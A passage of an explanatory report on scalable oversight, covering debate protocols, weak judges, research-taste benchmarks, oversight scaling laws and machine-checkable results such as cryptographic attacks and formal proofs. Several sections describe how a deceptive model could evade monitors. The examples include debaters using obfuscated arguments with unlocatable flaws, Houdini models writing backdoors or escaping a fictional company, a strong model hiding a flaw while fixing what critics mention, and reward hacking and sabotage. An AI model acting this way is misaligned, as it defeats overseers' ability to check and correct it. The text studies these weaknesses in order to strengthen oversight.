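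Asking the checker directly whether an answer was correct was close to useless on two of the three tests. The researchers measured the probability the checker gave to "yes" without letting it reason first, so this was a harsher test than the one Zhou and colleagues ran. Comparing the checker's own answer with the strong model's worked best on all three tests, most clearly in arithmetic, but it requires a checker that can solve the problem. When the strong model has found something the checker couldn't, a difference between their answers is little evidence of which one is right.

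### Naming the flaw

A verdict of "flawed" is hard to act on by itself, because the overseer has to decide whether to believe it. If the judge also locates the flaw, a person can check that step, as in Leike's example of the suspected bug. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well models detect flaws and how well they locate them. The dataset contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed solutions. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 judged the solutions. One of the eight, a version of Claude Sonnet, also decided whether the errors each model identified matched the experts' notes.

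On graduate-level science questions, the best model at telling correct solutions from flawed ones had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 0.80. Half of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted all of them would have scored 0.67. The model that was best at identifying the first error did so correctly in 69% of the flawed solutions.

Models also ranked differently on the two abilities. GPT-4o separated correct from flawed science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at naming the error. Comparing only their verdicts would have missed this difference.

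Judges had the most trouble with bad reasoning that led to a right conclusion. One test used arguments with a correct verdict on whether a program worked but a faulty explanation. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them. Human experts identified it in only 26%, which suggests that some cases were ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was correct. This may do no harm for a numerical answer, but in a mathematical proof or a safety argument, the overseer needs to check the reasoning.

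Judges also missed some flaws that a model can find with more information. When the researchers gave o3 a correct solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the author's in 79% of the science problems, compared with the best unaided score of 69%. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 91% and 87%. An overseer checking a new discovery has no correct solution to compare it with, although one might be available when practising on known results.

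People aren't necessarily better judges than models. A single clinician identified the error in 34% of the flawed medical answers, while the best model identified it in 80%. Several clinicians had worked together on the reference notes, so a panel might have found far more of the errors.

Experts wrote some of the flaws on purpose, and others were ordinary model mistakes. Recchia and colleagues caution that a deceptive model might make different kinds of errors.

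### Judging research proposals without an answer key

The experiments so far all had an answer key or expert notes on specific errors. Overseers often have neither, for example when they judge which research projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

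The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote several for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after the discussion, and used that researcher's preference as the label. The 77% is how often the label agreed with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

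The filtering mattered because, before discussion, experts' preferences matched only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. After discussion, agreement among strongly confident judgments was 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further.

The 77% therefore applies to experts on clear cases after discussion, whereas the models judged alone. In the LessWrong comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and questioned whether either side could have formed a considered opinion.

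The sample is also small. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is only about two standard errors above chance, and the other models' scores, the lowest of which was 41%, were all within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Some of the failures occurred because models often judged proposals by how well they answered the original question, even though the researchers' instructions said not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, far fewer than expected from guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so a better prompt might narrow the gap with the experts. Swapping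 the order of the two proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A deeper problem with interpreting scores on this test is that the labels record researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong about which project would succeed. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. An answer key settles such a disagreement about a mathematics problem, but here the overseer would have to run both projects, and even then one success might be luck. So TASTE can show that a model doesn't yet share the experts' judgment, but not that it has surpassed it.

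Models do much better at research when experiments provide the feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to design the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

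TasteVal and TASTE tested different models on different skills, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But it fits a prediction in the LessWrong discussion of TASTE, where the author expects models to get much better at research that produces a clear score, because developers can train on the score, but is unsure how far the improvement will carry over to research without one. If it carries over poorly, strong models will produce more and more proposals and safety arguments that no experiment can quickly settle, while the models available to judge them improve much more slowly.

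## Debate and critique with a weak judge

A weak judge working alone misses many of a strong model's errors, but a second strong model might point them out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two equally capable models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Developers would train the models on the judge's verdicts, and a trained model could then answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

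### Narrowing a dispute

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 64. The answer is 18, but one debater, Alice, says 19. The other, Bob, asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges a wrong one. They repeat this with each range Bob challenges, which in this example is always the upper half.

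| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 |
| 32 to 63 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 |
| 48 to 63 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 56 to 63 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 60 to 63 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 62 to 63 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |

In the last row, Alice has to claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 9. The judge has done six additions and checked one number instead of 64. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 rounds. If Alice had said 18 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to expose.

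Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out which questions a judge can settle with the help of debate. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P without help, and questions in NP if a model supplies the evidence. With two debaters who play as well as possible, and a polynomial number of rounds, the same judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and negative claims such as "Facebook contains no clique of 300". An opponent can refute that claim by naming such a clique, so if a strong opponent fails to do so, the judge has evidence that none exists.

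The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob must know the correct counts to tell which of Alice's is wrong, and the best known method of counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. So the theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can check, but not that real models could play the game well.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identifies handwritten digits from only six pixels of an image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters with opposing answers took turns choosing the pixels.

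### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions, and fixed several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. To address this, they saved a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

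They had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent can run a quick test to show that factors exist, so one of the two claims must be false, but identifying the false one would be a step towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof behind the test must have an error somewhere.

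Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because finding an error in the proof about the test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. They had more trouble with physics. A dishonest debater could pick a natural-sounding claim that would be true if the wrong answer were right and otherwise had about an even chance of being true, then build on it with more claims of the same kind, without knowing which were false. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two that the researchers mapped out had about 30 steps before the halfway point, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

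In a debate, the opponent looks for flaws so that the judge only has to check them, but the opponent may not be able to find them either. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, checking ten steps at random will find it only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion wrong.

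### Protocols that try to get around hidden flaws

Three later protocols build on one or the other of these conditions.

| Protocol | What it needs | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One truthful debater, and an argument written out in full | A fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | An honest opponent with somewhat more computing power, and an argument that tolerates small doubts | Settle the last and smallest claim |
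| Rewinding | A precisely specified computation that tolerates some errors, and a model with no outside memory | Spot checks, whose number depends on how many errors the computation tolerates |

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so the opponent can find a flaw by going through them in order and then point to it. The honest side does little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If a model drafted a long contract, for example, a person would judge a few sentences instead of reading all of it.

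The drawback is that a debater may reach its conclusion by a short route that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for the debater to write.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks one part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that part further. Apart from an initial reward for agreeing with Bob's opening estimate, Alice earns points only by spotting errors in his probabilities.

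Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is only ten percentage points off. If Alice hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, Bob will be off by about one point. So Alice gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can locate.

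But Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument, by doubting every part a little. Alice is sure to win only if the argument is *stable*, which means small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict survives as long as fewer than a sixth of all the studies are flawed. An argument with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Many mathematical proofs have this form, so the protocol seems better suited to weighing evidence than to checking proofs.

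Brown-Cohen and colleagues prioritized safety, so their protocol rejects even correct arguments if they are unstable. An honest Bob can still beat wrong arguments on average. Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

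Both debates still assume that one side is truthful. Guan and colleagues remove this assumption by questioning a single model whose state the verifier can save and restore, much as Barnes and Christiano questioned saved copies of a debater. The verifier restores the saved state after each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This has the same effect as making the model write down a complete record of its computation before the verifier reveals which entries it will inspect.

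The record includes answers to questions that only a person or an outside database can settle, and the verifier checks a random sample of those answers. The sample would miss a single false answer among millions, so the method only works when a few false answers can't change the result. If the result can be wrong only when more than 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks will find a false one about 95% of the time.

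Guan and colleagues tested the method with the six-pixel digit reader from the original debate experiment. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million partial views of an image, and the verifier typically checked about 76 of them. In the largest case, verification took 12% as long as direct computation, excluding a one-time preparation step. The model being checked took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

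The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. It also covers only whether the model carried out a specified computation correctly. Overseers could use it to check that a model applied a written procedure to a million documents, but a new plan or proof idea doesn't usually come with such a procedure.

### Judges who lack a text

Researchers testing debate need a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and one way to create that gap is to hide from the judge a text that the debaters can read. In the QuALITY experiments, judges answered questions about a long passage that they couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first such tests, in 2022, used very short debates and found no benefit. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did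 better with debate than with a baseline called *consultancy*. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers usually assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debates between two models, by contrast, persuasiveness helped judges.

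But consultancy with assigned answers is an easy baseline to beat, because it forces a model to defend answers it may know are wrong. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it chose, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

Experiments with hidden texts also don't test whether a weak judge can check difficult reasoning. A debater can supply the missing information by quoting the right sentence, which the judge may easily understand. The advantage of debate shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Kenton and colleagues tried many kinds of task in 2024 and found that debate consistently beat letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

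### Judges who lack ability

The other way to get a weak judge is to use a less capable model and show it everything, which is closer to how an overseer would check a discovery. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, then a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge labelled the solution right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

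The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's labels. The measure, macro-F1, averages two F1 scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
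| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap in either of the two pairs where the researchers tried it, so the benefit didn't come just from more computing power.

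Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but not in the two where the critic was no better. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help. The critic has to know something about the solution's correctness that the judge doesn't.

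Elasky and colleagues also looked at how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. For gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debates, where the model tended to summarise what the debaters had said. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking the problem themselves. There were only five pairs, and a weak critic always occurred with a passive judge, so the data can't show whether the critic or the judge mattered more.

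Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. So these experiments support asking for one independent critique, but provide little evidence for the step-by-step narrowing in the original theory. The disputes may have been simple enough to settle in one message.

When the critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed wrong solutions. If a critic misses the same errors as the model it is checking, the judge receives a wrong answer that two strong models support.

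A cooperative format may suit the weakest judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step to a consensus. Compared with debate, this made its weakest judge 6.3 percentage points more accurate and two stronger judges 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. But cooperation gives neither model a reason to expose the other, so it offers less protection if both would prefer the judge to accept a wrong answer.

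### People as judges

Debate has helped people more consistently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI models argue. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used ten less familiar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, so that most people wouldn't know the answers. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy again made no significant difference.

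The improvement was statistically significant, but the debate group's accuracy was still only 57.6%. With roughly 90 judges, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that just missed statistical significance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but doubtful for automated oversight. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI judges usually knew the answer beforehand and had much less to gain. The results were also mixed when the researchers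 told the models to hold a false belief, though following such an instruction may not be much like being mistaken.

Panels of AI judges did better when their members differed. After discussing a debate, panels of seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

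### Training on the judge's verdicts

In all of these results, the models weren't learning from the judge's verdicts. Judging is harder during training, because a model rewarded for winning debates may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on the verdicts of a weaker judge that stayed fixed. According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task well) compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. They also cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

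Even successful training would be only part of an argument that a model is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument for trusting the agent has four parts: it has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest once deployed, and its work can tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second part, since an agent could win debates using arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. The fourth part rules out delegating work in which a single hidden flaw could do great damage.

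### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model gets stronger. They set up games between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to defeat oversight, called the Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *g* and the Houdini's is *h*, the Guard's chance of winning is

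1 / (1 + 10^((*h* − *g*)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, while a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model had a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' replies, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The researchers estimated how a model's skill in each role rises with its general rating. They expected skill to stay flat among models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once models play about as well as the game allows. The table shows the estimated success rates for a Guard whose general rating is 400 points below the Houdini's.

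| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify and vote out a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge was barely better than chance. Debate still looks far better than the other games because a judge who flips a coin would win 50% of debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the others.

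More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they debated. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard, because stronger models more often wrote back doors that worked. Their working back doors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' natural errors were harder to spot. But the back doors only had to pass automatic tests, and many would have been obvious to a person.

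The success rates in the table already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so this helps only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If neither role has an advantage, one check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, but four checks across 100-point gaps all succeed less than 2% of the time. If Guards have a 600-point advantage, one check across the 400-point gap succeeds 76% of the time. Splitting the gap equally gives an overall success rate of 83% with two checks and 80% with four.

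This calculation assumes that a model that passes one check can be trusted to carry out the next, and that failures at different stages are independent. If one kind of deception works on every Guard, adding stages won't help.

### Answers written for a weak checker

Developers can also train the strong model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong prover writes solutions and a weaker verifier learns to tell which are correct. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained the prover to write both correct solutions that convince the verifier and wrong solutions that fool it, so that the verifier learned to resist tricks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that this training also made solutions easier for people to check when they had little time.

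A model that has to be both correct and easy to follow may get fewer problems right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The researchers report clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but they haven't yet measured the improvement with human readers. The translator also has to be faithful, because a clear, correct-looking version of a flawed solution would be worse than the original.

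Even clear solutions can be too long to check all at once. Zhang and colleagues analyse a setup in which a person questions a model about one small point at a time and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. For example, if a false claim passes each check half the time, it will pass all five of five checks only 3% of the time. If a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, because the person sometimes slips or the model sometimes explains badly, it will pass all five only 77% of the time.

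The guarantee depends on knowing how likely a false claim is to pass each check. We can work out this probability for a randomly chosen test of a conference timetable or a matrix calculation, but nobody has a comparable figure for a question about a research plan.

### Weak models that only comment

An overseer can ask even less of the weak model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a strong model's answer without judging it, for example by suggesting that the answer had missed a condition. The strong model then revised its answer.

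Comments from a model about a quarter of its size raised Phi-4-14B's score on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With a different pair of models, the score on competition mathematics rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

The comparison doesn't show how much the comments contributed. The strong model got a second attempt whenever it received a comment, and Jin and colleagues didn't test how well it would have done by criticising its own answer or by trying again with its first answer in view. Some of the largest gains come from a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 answers is right. The science score rose from 83.8% to 90.4% on that measure, but a user would still have to work out which of the 16 answers to believe.

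Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would after a helpful comment. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on instructions and from 38.2% to 42.7% on a set of science questions. The 42.7% was the best result from ten training stages, and by the last stage accuracy had fallen to 39.3%. The researchers decided which comments were helpful by checking whether the revised answers were correct. That requires an answer key or another reliable test, which an overseer won't have for many new discoveries.

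A weak model's comments therefore help a cooperative strong model improve, but they give an overseer little protection against an uncooperative one. The strong model decides what to do with each comment, and the weak model has no say in whether the result is accepted. A strong model that had hidden a flaw on purpose could fix whatever the weak model mentioned and leave the hidden flaw in place.

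## Results that a machine can check

A strong model may persuade people or weaker models to accept a false result, but persuasion has no effect on a program that only runs code, does a calculation or checks a formal proof. Such programs are far less capable than any language model, yet they can confirm some discoveries that only the strongest models have made. Running an attack shows that it works on the cases tried. A calculation can settle a single claim conclusively, and a formal proof can cover infinitely many cases.

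### Running an attack

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic designs that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Outsiders can easily check one of the attacks but would find the other very hard to check.

The easy result to check is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An attacker who can work out the secret key from the public one can forge signatures. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes the US standards agency was still considering.

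Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack. Anthropic also released a program that carries it out on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a practice target. A sceptic can check the attack in four steps:

1. Create a new pair of keys with HAWK's official software and put the secret key aside.
2. Give Anthropic's program only the public key. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.
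3. Sign a message with the key that the program returns.
4. Check the signature with the official software.

If the signature is valid, the attack worked. The sceptic doesn't need to know anything about lattices, the grids of points on which HAWK is based. But the keys have to be new, because someone who already knew a secret key could pretend to have recovered it.

The test provides no direct evidence about the two larger versions, which the designers had proposed for real use. Straznickas and Weis estimate that their attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ elementary operations, and HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Even the lower numbers of operations are far too large to carry out, so these estimates depend on a mathematical proof and a model of the computation required, which specialists had to check. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. Another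 cryptographer confirmed it on NIST's forum within about five hours of its publication, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026).

The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, and The Hacker News reports that NIST then marked it as withdrawn. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken, but that keeping it secure would make it too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

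The attack also shows how much a published idea can narrow a search. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, and Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Qtonic Quantum describes a weaker attack that another researcher had produced with GPT-5.6 eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

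Trying to run a claimed attack can also show that it doesn't work. In June 2026, four researchers published a different attack on HAWK, which they expected to run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending two days implementing it with help from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. The 51 failures are weak evidence by themselves, because at the earlier success rate, 51 attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. Stronger evidence came from a quantity related to the number of attempts needed, which rose 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. The attack paper's formula for the number of attempts implied roughly an eightfold rise. One of the four researchers later accepted that an assumption was invalid.

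A successful attack can be checked even when its method is secret. Saarinen used AI experiments to improve an attack on McEliece, an older encryption scheme, and recovered the secret keys of five public challenge problems. The organisers' scripts can confirm that the keys are right without any information about how Saarinen found them. Developers who withhold a method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026, could in principle offer similar evidence. This evidence would be strongest if outsiders chose the challenges, and it would show only that the attack works on keys of that kind.

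### An attack that nobody can run

Anthropic's other attack is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack applies to a version with seven. Cryptographers study such versions to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

An earlier attack had to try 256 values at one stage and look up the result for each in an enormous table. Mythos Preview found a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256 values, so a single lookup can replace the 256 lookups. Anthropic estimates that the new attack as a whole is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures running time.

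Nobody can time the attack, though, because it would take too long to run. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, says it would take 2⁸⁹ cipher operations once the attacker had the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. A machine that did a billion billion operations a second would need over a million years to encrypt the messages, and about 20 more years to do the rest.

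Anthropic's researchers therefore tested the attack in pieces. They ran the whole attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key, which has only about 17 million possible keys. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that they also recovered 50 out of 50 planted keys from the full-size seven-round cipher, but skipped the two parts that need too much computation to run. Instead, they supplied the table entry that should match and pointed out the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. The 50 successes are good evidence that the parts they ran work, since a 6% failure rate would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time, but they don't test the skipped parts.

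Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic is much more confident in a newer attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, though its researchers haven't finished analysing it. That attack recovers randomly chosen keys on a desktop computer.

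Green concludes that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are good at producing real results but even better at producing results that only look real, and telling them apart takes expert attention. Attacks that run don't require that attention. According to Qtonic Quantum, some cryptographers on NIST's forum wanted anyone announcing an AI-assisted attack to supply a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target.

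The AES case doesn't show that checking is harder than finding for the same model or person, because a strong model found the attack and people working outside their field checked it. Those people might never have found it themselves. But an overseer will usually be in their position, and spending a month checking each result is too slow if a model produces a new one every week.

### Calculating with a counterexample

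Some discoveries can be checked with a short calculation instead of a long run. A recent example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Its *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, equals 1 everywhere. Another map of the same kind, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes the first. The conjecture was that any such map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another map of this kind.

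Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in 2026, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample takes two calculations. One computes the determinant and confirms that the variables cancel, leaving a nonzero number. The other confirms that two different points give the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that output back to both points.

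The mathematician Terence Tao remarks in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A polynomial in three variables of degree at most 5 has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try. A computer can easily test any one of them, but choosing the right one to test takes good mathematical judgement or a great deal of luck.

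Green points out that many of the exciting recent results in mathematics are either simple counterexamples like this one or machine-checked proofs of well-understood theorems. This is partly a selection effect, since people can accept such results within days, while a result that takes months to check stays in doubt. Famous AI discoveries therefore probably make checking look easier than it is for model output in general.

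### How a small program checks a proof

A calculation with one example can refute a general claim but usually can't prove one. To prove a general claim, a model can write a formal proof. For example, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in the proof language Lean existed by the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. People had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

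Lean checks proofs with a small program called the *kernel*. A statement in Lean precisely describes what would count as evidence for it, and a proof is an object that fits the description. For example, "8051 is composite" can mean that there are two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. A proof then consists of the numbers 83 and 97, evidence that each is greater than 1, and evidence that they multiply to 8051. The kernel multiplies the numbers and accepts the proof. It would reject a proof that used 79 and 101, because their product is 7979.

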